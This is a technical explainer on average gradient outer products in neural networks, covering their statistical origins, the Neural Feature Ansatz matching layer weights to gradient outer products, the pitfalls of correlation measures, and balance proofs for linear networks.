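# Gradient outer products as a tool for understanding how neural networks learn

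## What is a gradient outer product, and what does it measure?

A gradient outer product is a square matrix built from the derivatives of a function. It shows how strongly the output responds when the input moves in any given direction. Averaging these matrices over a set of data points gives the average gradient outer product, or AGOP. Statisticians have used such averages since at least the early 1990s, mostly to find the few combinations of variables that a measured quantity depends on. Since 2022, deep learning researchers have computed them for neural networks to find which parts of the input a network relies on and how this changes during training.

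### Networks, training and features

A neural network turns an input vector x into an output through a series of layers. Each layer multiplies the vector it receives by a matrix of weights, W, and then applies a simple nonlinear function to every entry of the result. A common choice is the ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. If the input is a photograph, x lists the brightness of its pixels, and the output might be a score for whether the person in it wears glasses.

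The training loss is the network's average error on its training examples. Gradient descent lowers the loss by differentiating it with respect to every weight and adjusting each weight slightly in the direction that reduces it. Many training recipes add weight decay, which shrinks every weight by a small fraction at each step, so that weights that do little to reduce the loss decay toward zero.

The AGOP uses a different derivative. One holds the weights fixed and differentiates the output f(x) with respect to the input. The gradient ∇f(x) is then a list of d numbers, one for each input coordinate, and its first entry ∂f/∂x₁ is the rate at which the output changes when x₁ alone moves. (Outer products of gradients with respect to the weights also exist, but they describe directions in the space of weights and are a separate subject.)

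Feature learning happens when training changes which directions or patterns in the input a model responds to. A model can fit its training data without feature learning. In *Mechanism of feature learning in deep fully connected networks and kernel machines*, Radhakrishnan, Beaglehole and colleagues (2022) trained two networks to detect glasses in photographs of faces, one of them with its first layer frozen at its starting weights. Both networks fitted the training images equally well, but the one with the trainable first layer made clearly fewer errors on new images. Its first-layer weights had come to pick out a glasses-shaped pattern.

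Grokking is a sharp rise in test accuracy (accuracy on examples kept out of training) long after the model has fitted its training data perfectly. Training accuracy is flat by then, so explaining the rise requires looking inside the model. Researchers often call such a jump a "phase transition", a term from physics for abrupt changes like freezing. In machine learning, the term usually means only that an ability appears suddenly as training continues or as the data or model grows.

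### The definition

Write the gradient as a column and multiply it by itself written as a row. The product ∇f(x)∇f(x)ᵀ is a d × d matrix whose entry in row u and column v is (∂f/∂x_u)(∂f/∂x_v). The AGOP is its average over the n data points:

G = (1/n) Σᵢ ∇f(xᵢ) ∇f(xᵢ)ᵀ

The correct answers for the data points appear nowhere in this formula. They affect G only through the training of f.

One line of algebra gives the matrix its meaning. Take a direction z of length one. The rate at which f changes at the point x along z is ∇f(x)ᵀz, and the square of that number equals zᵀ∇f(x)∇f(x)ᵀz. Averaging over the data gives

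zᵀGz = (1/n) Σᵢ (∇f(xᵢ)ᵀz)²

so zᵀGz is the average squared rate of change of the output along z. The d × d numbers in G are enough to work this out for any direction one likes.

An eigenvector of G is a direction that G stretches without turning, and its eigenvalue is the stretch factor. For an eigenvector z of length one, zᵀGz equals the eigenvalue, so each eigenvalue is the mean squared derivative of the function along its eigenvector. This is the first lemma in *Active subspace methods in theory and practice* (Constantine, Dow and Wang, 2013). The eigenvector with the largest eigenvalue is therefore the direction to which the output is most sensitive on average. No eigenvalue can be negative, because each is an average of squares, and an eigenvalue of zero means that the derivative along that direction is zero at every data point. The eigenvalues sum to the mean squared length of the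 gradient, so dividing one eigenvalue by that sum gives the share of the model's overall sensitivity that lies along its eigenvector.

*K-Inverse-RFM* (2026) explains what the individual entries of the matrix measure. A diagonal entry is the mean squared derivative of the output with respect to one input coordinate. An off-diagonal entry is the average product of the output's derivatives with respect to two different coordinates, and it is large and positive when both coordinates tend to push the output the same way at the same inputs.

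For images, the diagonal can be drawn as a picture, with one entry per pixel (or per colour channel of a pixel). Radhakrishnan and colleagues did this for a network that recognised lipstick in photographs with 90.79% accuracy, and the bright region was the eyes. To test whether the network relied on the eyes, they altered the test images. Replacing the lips in every face with those of one particular person lowered accuracy by 3.66%, while replacing the eyes in the same way, using a mask made from the AGOP's diagonal, lowered it by 27.22%, to slightly above chance. The two patches may have differed in size, so the comparison is rough, but a gap that large is hard to explain by patch size alone.

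Classifiers usually have several outputs, f₁ to f_c. The Jacobian J(x), the c × d matrix of all the partial derivatives, then replaces the gradient, and G is the average of J(x)ᵀJ(x). Tansley, Massart and Cartis (2025) point out in *On the Neural Feature Ansatz for Deep Neural Networks* that this product is the sum of the gradient outer products of the separate outputs. The interpretation is the same as before, except that zᵀGz is now the average squared length of the change in the whole output vector.

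### Two worked examples

Let f = 3x₁ + 4x₂. The gradient is (3, 4) at every point, so G has the rows (9, 12) and (12, 16) whatever the data. Multiplying G by (0.6, 0.8) gives (15, 20), so (0.6, 0.8) is an eigenvector with eigenvalue 25. The other eigenvector is (0.8, −0.6), with eigenvalue 0, because the two terms of f cancel along that direction. The function therefore uses a single quantity, 0.6x₁ + 0.8x₂, and multiplies it by five. The diagonal entries of G, 9 and 16, show only that f depends on both inputs, and more on the second. The off-diagonal 12s are needed to see that it depends on them through one combination.

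The average gradient, (3, 4), would have worked just as well here, but it can miss directions that matter when positive and negative values cancel. Take f = x₁x₂ on three-dimensional inputs whose coordinates are independent standard Gaussians (mean 0, variance 1). The gradient is (x₂, x₁, 0), which averages to (0, 0, 0), the same as for a constant function. The outer product has x₂² and x₁² on its diagonal and x₁x₂ beside them. The squares can't cancel because they are never negative, and they average to 1, while x₁x₂ averages to 0. The averaged outer product is therefore diag(1, 1, 0), which correctly shows two directions that matter and one that does not.

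Constantine and colleagues describe G as the uncentred covariance of the gradient. It is the sum of the outer product of the mean gradient with itself and the covariance of the gradients around their mean. The two examples are extreme cases, because the covariance is zero for the linear function and the mean gradient is zero for the product.

The two equal eigenvalues for the product x₁x₂ also mean that the matrix identifies the plane of x₁ and x₂ but no preferred axes within it. This is appropriate because the function can be written equally well as (s² − t²)/2, using the rotated coordinates s = (x₁ + x₂)/√2 and t = (x₁ − x₂)/√2.

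### The fitted model and the target

Both examples are multi-index functions, which vary in only a few directions of their input. They can be written as f(x) = g(Ax), where A is a matrix with r rows, r is smaller than d, and g can be any function of r variables. The linear example has r = 1 and the product has r = 2. For smooth functions, Tansley and colleagues give two equivalent conditions. The first is that moving x at right angles to some r-dimensional subspace never changes f, and the second is that the gradient lies in that subspace at every point. Multi-index functions matter in learning theory because a learner that finds the subspace then has to solve an r-dimensional problem instead of a d-dimensional one, and r may be 2 when d is in the thousands.

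The second example used the true target function instead of a trained model, and averaged over the whole data distribution, here a Gaussian, instead of a list of data points. A gradient outer product computed this way is called an *expected* gradient outer product, or EGOP. For a multi-index target, every gradient lies in the relevant subspace, so every eigenvector with a non-zero eigenvalue does too. Trivedi, Wang and colleagues (2014) note in *A Consistent Estimator of the Expected Gradient Outerproduct* that, under mild conditions, the columns of the EGOP span exactly the relevant subspace.

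The AGOP of a trained network differs from the EGOP of its target because it averages over a finite sample and because it uses the network's gradients instead of the target's. Trivedi and colleagues show that if the true gradients were available at n random points and none were longer than R, the error of the average would be at most (6R²/√n)(√(ln d) + √(ln 1/δ)), with probability at least 1 − δ. Finite sampling is the less serious problem because this bound depends on the dimension d only through √(ln d).

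The matrix uses the model's gradients, which can be badly wrong even when its outputs are nearly correct. Suppose a network has learned x₁x₂ + 0.01·sin(100x₃) instead of x₁x₂. Its outputs are never off by more than 0.01. But the derivative of the added term is cos(100x₃), whose square averages about one half, so the matrix becomes diag(1, 1, 0.5) and the irrelevant input x₃ looks half as important as x₁ or x₂.

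In practice, the AGOP and EGOP can agree well. In *Feature learning as alignment*, Beaglehole, Mitliagkas and Agarwala (2024) trained a network on Gaussian inputs with more than five coordinates. The target arranges five of the coordinates in a ring and sums the products of neighbours. Its EGOP has 2s on the diagonal of a 5 × 5 block, 1s and 0s elsewhere in the block, and zeros outside it. The trained network's AGOP closely resembled this matrix. For kernel regression, a classical method that predicts from the similarity of a new input to the training inputs, *Average Gradient Outer Product in kernel regression provably recovers the central subspace* (2026) proves that the AGOP finds the relevant subspace of multi-index targets.

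However, the AGOP does not always agree with the EGOP. A proposition in *Deep Learning as Neural Low-Degree Filtering* (2026) describes a setting with Gaussian inputs in which the share of a fitted model's AGOP that lies in the target's directions shrinks to zero. The proof averages over fresh inputs, so the problem is in the fitted function, and averaging over more data points would not fix it. The two theorems must rest on different assumptions. Whether an AGOP can stand in for the EGOP has to be checked for each kind of model and amount of data.

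### The version at a hidden layer

The AGOP can also be computed for the input to any layer of the network. Let x_ℓ be the vector that enters layer ℓ, and treat the rest of the network, from that layer to the output, as a function of x_ℓ alone. To get the AGOP at layer ℓ, we multiply this function's gradient with respect to x_ℓ by its own transpose and average over the same data. At the first layer, this is the ordinary AGOP. For convolutional and attention layers, which apply the same weights to many image patches or text positions, Beaglehole and colleagues also average over the patches or positions.

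The hidden-layer matrices are often much smaller. In one of the networks of Radhakrishnan and colleagues, the colour photographs had 27,648 input values, so the first-layer AGOP had about 764 million entries, while the hidden layers had 64 units each and 64 × 64 matrices. Hidden-layer matrices are also harder to interpret, because a direction among hidden units can't be viewed as a picture. They have no EGOP to be checked against, because the target function has no hidden layers. Each has the same shape as WᵀW, where W is the layer's weight matrix, and the Neural Feature Ansatz is the conjecture that in trained networks the two matrices match, up to a power and a constant factor.

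### Statistical origins

The matrix comes from regression with many variables. In *Structure Adaptive Approach for Dimension Reduction*, Hristache, Juditsky and colleagues (2001) average the outer products of the gradients of an unknown regression function and use the eigenvectors as a basis for the relevant subspace. They cite Samarov (1993) for the observation that the function varies most along the first eigenvector. The gradients have to be estimated from noisy observations, usually by fitting a small linear model in a window around each point. With d variables, each window must contain at least d + 1 points. Data are so sparse in high dimensions that the window's width can shrink only like n^(−1/d), where n is the number of observations. With ten variables, halving the width requires about a thousand times as much data.

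Hristache and colleagues avoided this problem by refining their estimate repeatedly. They first used round windows to estimate the relevant directions roughly. They then narrowed the windows along those directions, stretched them along all the others so that each window still held enough points, and estimated again. When the relevant subspace has at most three dimensions, the error of the final estimate falls like n^(−1/2), the usual rate for estimating a few parameters. To keep opposite gradients from cancelling, they multiplied the gradient by various test functions before averaging it. In the example f = x₁x₂, the mean gradient is (0, 0, 0), but multiplying by x₁ before averaging gives (0, 1, 0), and multiplying by x₂ gives (1, 0, 0).

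Trivedi and colleagues argued that a crude estimate is enough for prediction. They smoothed the data with a kernel, took differences between the smoothed values at x + t and x − t along each coordinate, averaged the outer products, and proved that the result converges to the EGOP as data grow. They then used the matrix to define a distance that is large when two inputs differ in directions that strongly affect the output. In a synthetic test with 50 inputs of steeply falling importance, a simpler method that weights each coordinate separately did well until they rotated the inputs at random. The rotation hardly affected the EGOP-based distance. *The Expected Jacobian Outerproduct* (Trivedi and Wang, 2020) extended the approach to classification with several classes. *Efficient Estimation of the Central Mean Subspace via Smoothed Gradient Outer Products* (Yuan, Xu and colleagues, 2023) reached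 the n^(−1/2) rate, with a constant that depends on the dimension, for a general class of input distributions with Gaussian or heavier tails.

Engineers arrived at the same matrix while studying computer simulations. Their function is a simulation that is slow to run and has perhaps a hundred parameters, and software can often differentiate it exactly. Constantine and colleagues call the span of the leading eigenvectors the active subspace, and they build a fast approximation of the simulation on it. *Active subspaces* (Constantine, 2015) is a book about the method. A neural network resembles both the simulation and the regression problem. Its gradients can be computed exactly and quickly, as with the simulation, but the network is only an estimate of the target function we want to understand, as in regression.

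### What the matrix leaves out

The AGOP depends on the units of the input. Suppose we measure x₁ from the first example in units ten times as large, so that x₁ = 10u. The function becomes 30u + 4x₂, its matrix has the rows (900, 120) and (120, 16), and the leading direction changes from (0.6, 0.8) to about (0.99, 0.13), though the underlying relationship is the same. Comparing the importance of two inputs therefore requires deciding what counts as an equally large change in each. The scale of the output matters less, since doubling f multiplies the whole matrix by four but doesn't change the directions. Beaglehole and colleagues compare matrices by cosine similarity, which ignores overall size.

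The AGOP also depends on where the data lie. If the mean of x₁ in the second example shifts from 0 to 3, diag(1, 1, 0) becomes diag(1, 10, 0), because the derivative with respect to x₂ is x₁, which is now usually large. Engineers face the same problem. *Lecture4 Active Subspaces*, a set of university course slides, raises the question of how sensitive the results are to the input distribution, "which is typically not known". For a trained network, the training data are at least known, but an AGOP computed on one data set may not hold for another.

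Averaging hides how the gradient differs between inputs. The function x₁x₂ responds only to x₂ at the point (5, 0, 0) and only to x₁ at (0, 5, 0), but the average gives the two variables equal weight. For the same reason, quite different functions can have the same matrix. The bowl (x₁² + x₂²)/2 has the gradient (x₁, x₂, 0), and with the same Gaussian inputs its EGOP is diag(1, 1, 0), identical to that of the saddle x₁x₂. The matrix measures how strongly each direction matters, but not what the function does along it.

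The AGOP can miss sharp changes altogether. Constantine and colleagues warn that when a function varies only in a small part of its domain, a sample of gradients may miss the directions along which it varies, and they give step functions in high dimensions as an extreme case. A perfect step has zero gradient everywhere except at the jump, so one computes a classifier's AGOP from its continuous scores rather than from its final label.

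Finally, the AGOP at the input does not depend on how a network computes its function. Two networks that compute the same function have the same input gradients, and so the same AGOP at the input. *SGD Selects Initialization-Dependent Representation in Overparameterized ReLU Networks* (Tsikouras, Pantis and colleagues, 2026) studies networks with one hidden layer of ReLU units fitting a linear target. With two hidden units, a perfect fit requires one unit to point along the target direction and the other directly against it. With four or more, there are infinitely many perfect fits whose units point in other directions, and all of them have the same rank-one AGOP at the input. Only the AGOPs at the hidden layers can differ between such networks.

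## Do trained weights match the gradient outer product?

According to the Neural Feature Ansatz (NFA), training leads each layer of a network to amplify the directions in its input that the final output is most sensitive to. (An ansatz is an educated guess about the form of an answer.) Measurements on trained networks mostly agree, with a match that is usually very close in the first layer and looser in deeper layers. But the reported correlations are easy to overinterpret, because the matrices being compared can correlate strongly before a network has learned anything.

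### The neural feature matrix

The weight matrix W of a layer with d inputs and k units is k × d, so one can't compare it directly with the AGOP at the layer's input, which is d × d. The comparison uses the d × d matrix WᵀW, which Radhakrishnan and colleagues call the neural feature matrix, or NFM. For a direction z of length one,

zᵀWᵀWz = |Wz|²

so the NFM gives the squared length of the layer's response to a unit step along z, before the nonlinear function acts. Its top eigenvector is the direction that the layer amplifies most. An eigenvalue of zero marks a direction that the layer discards, and later layers have no way to recover it. Each diagonal entry is the sum of the squared weights attached to one input.

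The NFM doesn't show where in its output the layer maps the directions it amplifies. Rotating the output by Q replaces W with QW but leaves the NFM unchanged, because (QW)ᵀQW = WᵀW. Before training, the weights are random and the layer amplifies all directions roughly equally, so the NFM resembles a multiple of the identity matrix.

The definitions of the NFM and AGOP don't guarantee that they match. Suppose the first layer has two units and W = diag(10, 1), and the next layer gives the first unit zero weight and outputs the second unchanged. The network computes f = x₂, so its NFM is diag(100, 1), while its AGOP is diag(0, 1). The first layer multiplies x₁ by 10 even though x₁ has no effect on the output. The ansatz is the claim that trained networks don't amplify irrelevant inputs in this way.

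### The ansatz and its power

The preprint of Radhakrishnan and colleagues, which became a paper in *Science* in 2024, states that for every layer ℓ of a trained network

W_ℓᵀW_ℓ ∝ G_ℓ

where G_ℓ is the AGOP at that layer's input and ∝ means "equals, up to a constant factor". It also states that this holds throughout training. Later papers usually write W_ℓᵀW_ℓ ∝ G_ℓˢ for some power s > 0. Raising G to a power keeps its eigenvectors and raises each eigenvalue to that power. All versions therefore agree about which directions a layer singles out, but they disagree about how much more it amplifies the leading ones.

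The papers differ on the value of s. The preprint's formula has no exponent, so s = 1. Tansley and colleagues attribute s = 1/2 to the *Science* version, and they argue that s should be 1/L in a linear network, which has L layers and no nonlinear functions. *The Features at Convergence Theorem* (Boix-Adsera, Mallinar and colleagues, 2025) allows any positive s.

In a linear network, the power of the AGOP that matches the first layer's NFM depends on depth. Suppose every layer multiplies its input by diag(3, 1). With two layers, the output is (9x₁, x₂), the AGOP is diag(81, 1), and the first layer's NFM is diag(9, 1), the square root of the AGOP. With five layers, the AGOP is diag(59049, 1) and the NFM is still diag(9, 1), which is now the fifth root. Boix-Adsera and colleagues trained linear networks of several depths and found a cosine similarity close to 1 between the first layer's NFM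 and the AGOP raised to the power 1/L, where L is the number of layers. This rule covers only linear networks. For other networks, the exponent s is a free choice, which makes the conjecture easier to satisfy.

### The founding evidence

Radhakrishnan and colleagues tested the ansatz, without raising the AGOP to a power, on 127 classification tasks. Of these, 121 used tabular data from a standard benchmark, with about 29 input columns on average. For each task, they trained a fully connected ReLU network with five hidden layers of 1,024 units. They started the first layer's weights near zero, with a standard deviation of 0.0001, to reduce the influence of the random start. After training, they computed the Pearson correlation between the entries of the NFM and the corresponding entries of the AGOP. The median correlation was above 0.85. As a baseline, they correlated the trained NFM with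 the NFM before training, and these correlations were consistently lower.

The other six tasks used images. Five were yes-or-no questions about photographs of faces from the CelebA dataset, and the sixth was reading digits from the Street View House Numbers (SVHN) dataset. These networks had five hidden layers of 64 units. The correlations between NFM and AGOP after training were as follows.

| Layer | Smiling | Glasses | Rosy cheeks | Five o'clock shadow | Necktie | SVHN |
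|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.95 |
| 2 | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.92 | 0.86 |
| 3 | 0.94 | 0.69 | 0.87 | 0.88 | 0.94 | 0.77 |
| 4 | 0.97 | 0.73 | 0.78 | 0.92 | 0.90 | 0.76 |
| 5 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.96 | 0.82 | 0.60 |

In every column, the first layer has the best match or comes within 0.01 of it. The middle layers are less consistent, and on SVHN the match weakens steadily with depth. The baseline correlations between the trained and initial NFMs were below 0.01 in the first layer and ranged from about 0.14 to 0.43 in the others.

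For the first layer, one can also compare the matrices by eye, by drawing an eigenvector's 27,648 entries as a colour picture. Radhakrishnan and colleagues drew the top eigenvectors of the NFM and the AGOP for four of the face tasks. In each case, the two pictures looked identical and highlighted features relevant to the task.

In further tests on the 121 tables, the median correlation stayed above 0.65 in every layer with four other nonlinear functions, a different optimiser and ordinary starting weights. The correlation was higher in narrower networks and with smaller starting weights. Other theory predicts more feature learning under the same two conditions, which suggests that the correlation reflects feature learning. These results also mean that the figure of 0.85 comes from a setting that favours the ansatz.

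Radhakrishnan and colleagues computed the "trained NFM" in these comparisons as (W − W₀)ᵀ(W − W₀), where W₀ are the starting weights, rather than as WᵀW. Subtracting W₀ makes almost no difference in a first layer that starts near zero, but in deeper layers it removes a random component that is still part of the weights the network uses. The deeper rows of the table may therefore overstate how well WᵀW itself matches the gradient outer product.

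The other choice is the baseline. To credit training with the match between the NFM and the AGOP, one would need to know how well they matched before training. Comparing the trained NFM with the initial NFM only shows that training changed the weights.

### How to read the correlations

The simplest measure of similarity between two matrices A and B is the cosine. One writes out the entries of each matrix as a long list, treats the lists as vectors, and takes the cosine of the angle between them:

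ρ(A, B) = tr(AᵀB) / (‖A‖ ‖B‖)

Here tr is the sum of the diagonal entries, and ‖A‖ is the square root of the sum of A's squared entries. In general, the cosine can be anything from −1 to 1, but it can't be negative for the NFM and the AGOP because both are positive semi-definite, meaning that they have no negative eigenvalues. If A has eigenvalues λᵢ with eigenvectors uᵢ, and B has eigenvalues μⱼ with eigenvectors vⱼ, the numerator is the sum of λᵢμⱼ(uᵢᵀvⱼ)² over all pairs, and none of these terms is negative. The sum is zero only if every eigenvector of A with a nonzero eigenvalue is at right angles to every eigenvector of B with a nonzero eigenvalue.

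Unrelated matrices can therefore score very high. For example, two 100 × 100 diagonal matrices could have 1s along the diagonal, except for a 2 in the first position of one and in the second position of the other. Their leading eigenvectors, the directions each matrix weights most, are perpendicular. Their cosine is still 102/103, or about 0.99, because both matrices are close to the identity.

Tansley and colleagues trained a network with five linear layers and compared the first layer's NFM with the fifth root of the AGOP. Training raised the cosine between the two matrices from 0.915 to 1.000. Taking the fifth root probably contributed to the high starting value. It shrinks a ratio of 100,000 between two eigenvalues to 10, which makes the matrix more like a multiple of the identity, and a randomly initialised NFM tends to look like that too.

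The Pearson correlation, which Radhakrishnan and colleagues and Boix-Adsera and colleagues used, is the cosine after subtracting the mean of each matrix's entries from that matrix. It can be negative. For diag(1, 0) and diag(0, 1), the cosine is 0 and the Pearson correlation is −1/3. Subtracting the means removes a constant background that the two matrices share, but not a shared diagonal, so the Pearson correlation in the 100 × 100 example is still 0.99.

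The baseline also depends on the size of the matrix. The cosine between the identity and a matrix with a single non-zero eigenvalue is 1/√d, which is 0.125 for d = 64 and 0.006 for d = 27,648. If the initial NFM is close to the identity and a few directions dominate the trained one, the baseline will be tiny in the first layer of an image network and higher in a hidden layer with 64 units. Radhakrishnan and colleagues found this pattern, so much of the difference between their baselines is probably due to matrix size.

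A correlation can also understate how well the two matrices match. Suppose G has one eigenvalue of 100 and 99 eigenvalues of 1, and the NFM is exactly its square root. The matrices have the same eigenvectors and the ansatz holds exactly with s = 1/2, but the cosine between them is 0.78. If a test compares the NFM with G itself, without a power, a middling value might mean that the layer amplifies the wrong directions, or that it amplifies the right ones in different proportions from G. Comparing eigenvectors, as in the pictures of faces, helps to distinguish these cases.

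### A control for the shared weights

There is a further reason to expect some correlation without learning, which is that the AGOP contains the weights. Let h = Wx be the vector that the layer produces before its nonlinear function. By the chain rule, the gradient with respect to x is Wᵀ times the gradient with respect to h. The AGOP is therefore

G = WᵀKW

where K is the average outer product of the gradients with respect to h. The NFM is the same expression with K removed. If K were a multiple of the identity, the match would be exact, and even an arbitrary K leaves W on both sides of the product.

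Beaglehole and colleagues measured how much of the match comes from this shared factor. They used the network trained on the ring of five coordinates, a task they call the chain monomial. At the end of training, the cosine between its NFM and AGOP was 0.93. The standard deviation of K's eigenvalues was 5.9 times their mean, so K was far from the identity. They then replaced K with a matrix Q that had the same eigenvalues but random eigenvectors, and compared the NFM with WᵀQW. The cosine fell to 0.53, and the ring pattern was no longer clear in WᵀQW.

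For this network, the correlation of 0.93 should be compared with 0.53 rather than 0, because the shared weights and the eigenvalues of K are enough to produce a correlation of 0.53. Reaching 0.93 also requires the eigenvectors of K to point in particular directions relative to W, so the later layers have to respond most to what the first layer amplifies. Beaglehole and colleagues report the same result on CelebA. The control is more informative than the original baseline because it holds the trained weights fixed and disrupts only their relation to the rest of the network.

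### Later measurements

Beaglehole and colleagues also followed the correlation during training, in fully connected networks on six image datasets, in a convolutional network, and in a small GPT-style language model trained on Shakespeare. They chose large starting weights W₀, which make the match harder to achieve. They computed the cosine with the full weights W, then again with W − W₀ in place of W in both matrices. The cosine using W − W₀ was consistently higher, especially early in training and in deeper layers. In most of their settings the two converged by the end of training, as the changes in the weights outgrew the starting weights.

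These curves are evidence against the claim that the match holds throughout training, at least for the full weights. In ReLU networks with two hidden layers, trained on Gaussian data, the plain correlation started small and became high only as training went on. The ansatz is therefore better supported for trained networks than for the whole of training.

In a test closer to ordinary practice, Boix-Adsera and colleagues trained ReLU networks with five hidden layers on MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (small photographs of ten kinds of object) until the networks fitted the training data. They used standard starting weights and a weight decay of 0.0001, and repeated each run five times. They plotted the Pearson correlation between WᵀW and the AGOP at every hidden layer, without subtracting the starting weights. They did the same for FACT, a formula for WᵀW that is exact once training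 with weight decay has converged. At the end of training, FACT generally correlated more highly with WᵀW than the AGOP did. The ansatz is therefore an approximation even in the kind of network it was proposed for.

For the first three layers on CIFAR-10, they also plotted the correlations for each epoch (one pass through the training data). FACT's correlation with WᵀW stayed low for most of training, then rose sharply to near-perfect. A close match in the finished network can thus appear very late in training, so it is little evidence of how the weights developed.

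### Reading weights as a record

Where the match is close, a layer's weights can show which inputs matter to the output. The NFM alone shows only which directions the layer amplifies, and a later layer might ignore or cancel them. If the NFM is proportional to a power of the AGOP, the output is also sensitive to the strongly amplified directions. Someone who can differentiate a network's output but can't see its weights can also use the AGOP to estimate the first layer's NFM. They can't recover W itself, because rotating the layer's output changes W but not the NFM.

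The trained weights reflect the features a network uses, which may not be the ones its designers intended. When Radhakrishnan and colleagues trained a network to classify images that joined CIFAR-10 photographs to MNIST digits, it mostly ignored the photographs. The diagonal of the first layer's NFM was concentrated on the digit, and the AGOP, which had a correlation of 0.85 with the NFM, showed that changing the digit's pixels affected the output most.

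They also used a trained network's first-layer NFM to choose inputs. For several CelebA tasks, they kept only the 2% of pixel values (553 of 27,648) with the largest entries on the NFM's diagonal and trained new networks from scratch on the masked images. Accuracy generally rose. The selected pixels were evidently useful for the task itself, since networks with different random starting weights could also learn from them.

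## Why does training bring the weights and gradients into line?

The match between a layer's weights and its AGOP has been fully proved for deep linear networks, where it holds because gradient descent leaves a certain quantity unchanged. For nonlinear networks, the main theorem covers only the start of training, when the first updates change the weights along directions that also dominate the AGOP. Nobody has proved in general that the match persists or improves after that.

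### Balanced layers in linear networks

A linear network with L layers computes f(x) = W_L⋯W₂W₁x. Its Jacobian J is the product of all the weight matrices and is the same at every input, so the AGOP is JᵀJ for any dataset.

Two neighbouring layers are balanced if W₁W₁ᵀ = W₂ᵀW₂. For a direction u among the hidden units between them, uᵀW₁W₁ᵀu = |W₁ᵀu|² measures how strongly the first layer can drive the hidden units along u, and uᵀW₂ᵀW₂u = |W₂u|² measures how strongly the second layer amplifies u. In a balanced network, these two quantities are equal for every u.

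For two layers, the AGOP is

G = (W₂W₁)ᵀ(W₂W₁) = W₁ᵀ(W₂ᵀW₂)W₁

Balance lets us replace W₂ᵀW₂ with W₁W₁ᵀ:

G = W₁ᵀ(W₁W₁ᵀ)W₁ = (W₁ᵀW₁)(W₁ᵀW₁) = (W₁ᵀW₁)²

Taking the square root of both sides gives W₁ᵀW₁ = G^(1/2). This is the Neural Feature Ansatz with s = 1/2, and the constant of proportionality is one.

With three layers, the same replacement works from the output inwards, and each replacement adds a power:

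G = W₁ᵀW₂ᵀ(W₃ᵀW₃)W₂W₁ = W₁ᵀ(W₂ᵀW₂)²W₁ = (W₁ᵀW₁)³

Radhakrishnan and colleagues proved the two-layer case. Tansley and colleagues extended it to any number of layers, with the general result W₁ᵀW₁ = G^(1/L).

A simple check is a network where each layer is a single weight of 2. With two layers, f = 4x, so the gradient is 4 and the AGOP is 16. With three layers, f = 8x, so the gradient is 8 and the AGOP is 64. The square root of 16 and the cube root of 64 are both 4, the square of the first weight.

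The result would be of little use if training destroyed the balance, but it doesn't. Suppose training follows gradient flow, an idealised gradient descent with infinitely small steps. The loss depends on the weights only through J = W₂W₁. Writing E for the derivative of the loss with respect to J, the chain rule gives

dW₁/dt = −W₂ᵀE and dW₂/dt = −EW₁ᵀ

By the product rule, W₁W₁ᵀ and W₂ᵀW₂ then both change at the rate −(W₂ᵀEW₁ᵀ + W₁EᵀW₂). Their difference stays constant, so layers that start balanced remain balanced. The same argument applies to each neighbouring pair in a deeper network.

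This theorem explains why the match persists, but not how it arises, because the match holds at every moment, including before the first step, when the network has learned nothing. The theorem also requires starting weights that ordinary random initialization doesn't produce. In a balanced network with a single output, every weight matrix must have rank one, because W_L is a single row and each earlier layer has the same rank as the next.

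### How weight decay creates balance

If the two single-weight layers instead have weights 4 and 1, the network still computes 4x and its AGOP is still 16, with a square root of 4, but the first layer's NFM is 16. Gradient flow keeps the difference between the squared weights at 15, however well the network fits its data.

Weight decay removes the difference between W₁W₁ᵀ and W₂ᵀW₂. It adds −λW to each layer's rate of change, where λ sets its strength, which makes both products shrink at the rate 2λ. The terms from the loss still cancel, so the difference after time t is e^(−2λt) times its starting value. In the example, the difference falls from 15 to 0.15 when 2λt reaches about 4.6.

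Tansley and colleagues use this to prove that the gap between G and (W₁ᵀW₁)^L shrinks at least as fast as a constant times e^(−2λt). For the gap between G^(1/L) and W₁ᵀW₁, the guaranteed rate is only e^(−2λt/L), because taking a root makes small numbers larger. For example, the fifth root of 0.00001 is 0.1. In their experiments, deeper networks did align more slowly.

These bounds limit the absolute size of the gap, so they also hold when weight decay shrinks all the weights to zero and the network learns nothing. That happened in one of their experiments, with λ = 0.01 and a target made of Gaussian bumps.

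Their main experiments used stacks of linear layers followed by a single ReLU layer, with 20 inputs and 2,048 training points, and they computed the AGOP of the linear part only. Of the exponents they tried, 1/L gave the best match for balanced starts whatever the weight decay, and for ordinary starts once the weight decay was large enough. The table gives the final cosine between W₁ᵀW₁ and G^(1/L) for networks with five linear layers, trained on targets that depend on 5 or on all 20 input directions. SGD (stochastic gradient descent) computes each step from a small random batch of examples, momentum carries part of the previous step into the next, and Adam adapts the step size for each weight.

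| Weight decay λ | SGD, 5 directions | SGD with momentum, 5 | Adam, 5 | SGD, 20 directions | SGD with momentum, 20 | Adam, 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.00001 | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.83 | 0.94 |
| 0.0001 | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.87 | 0.95 |
| 0.001 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.92 | 0.98 |
| 0.01 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.93 | 0.99 |

Before training, the cosine was about 0.92 in a network of this depth. This starting value should be similar for both kinds of target, because the AGOP of a linear stack depends only on its weights. The value of 0.83 is so probably a worse match than the network started with. Fitting the data did not by itself improve the match, but stronger weight decay did with every optimiser in the table.

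### Alignment between the weights and K

The linear proof fails when there is a ReLU between the layers. The ReLU switches each hidden unit on for some inputs and off for others, so W₂ᵀW₂ is no longer directly next to W₁ in the formula for G. Most of the conservation law also fails. Nyström (2026), in *A Commutator Framework for Selective Spectral Alignment in Deep Neural Networks*, notes that in a ReLU network without biases, gradient flow still conserves one quantity for each hidden unit, the squared length of its incoming weights minus that of its outgoing weights.

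Beaglehole and colleagues instead start from the chain-rule formula G = WᵀKW, where K is the gradient outer product with respect to the layer's pre-activations, h = Wx. This formula also holds for nonlinear networks, and it turns the ansatz into a claim about how K relates to W.

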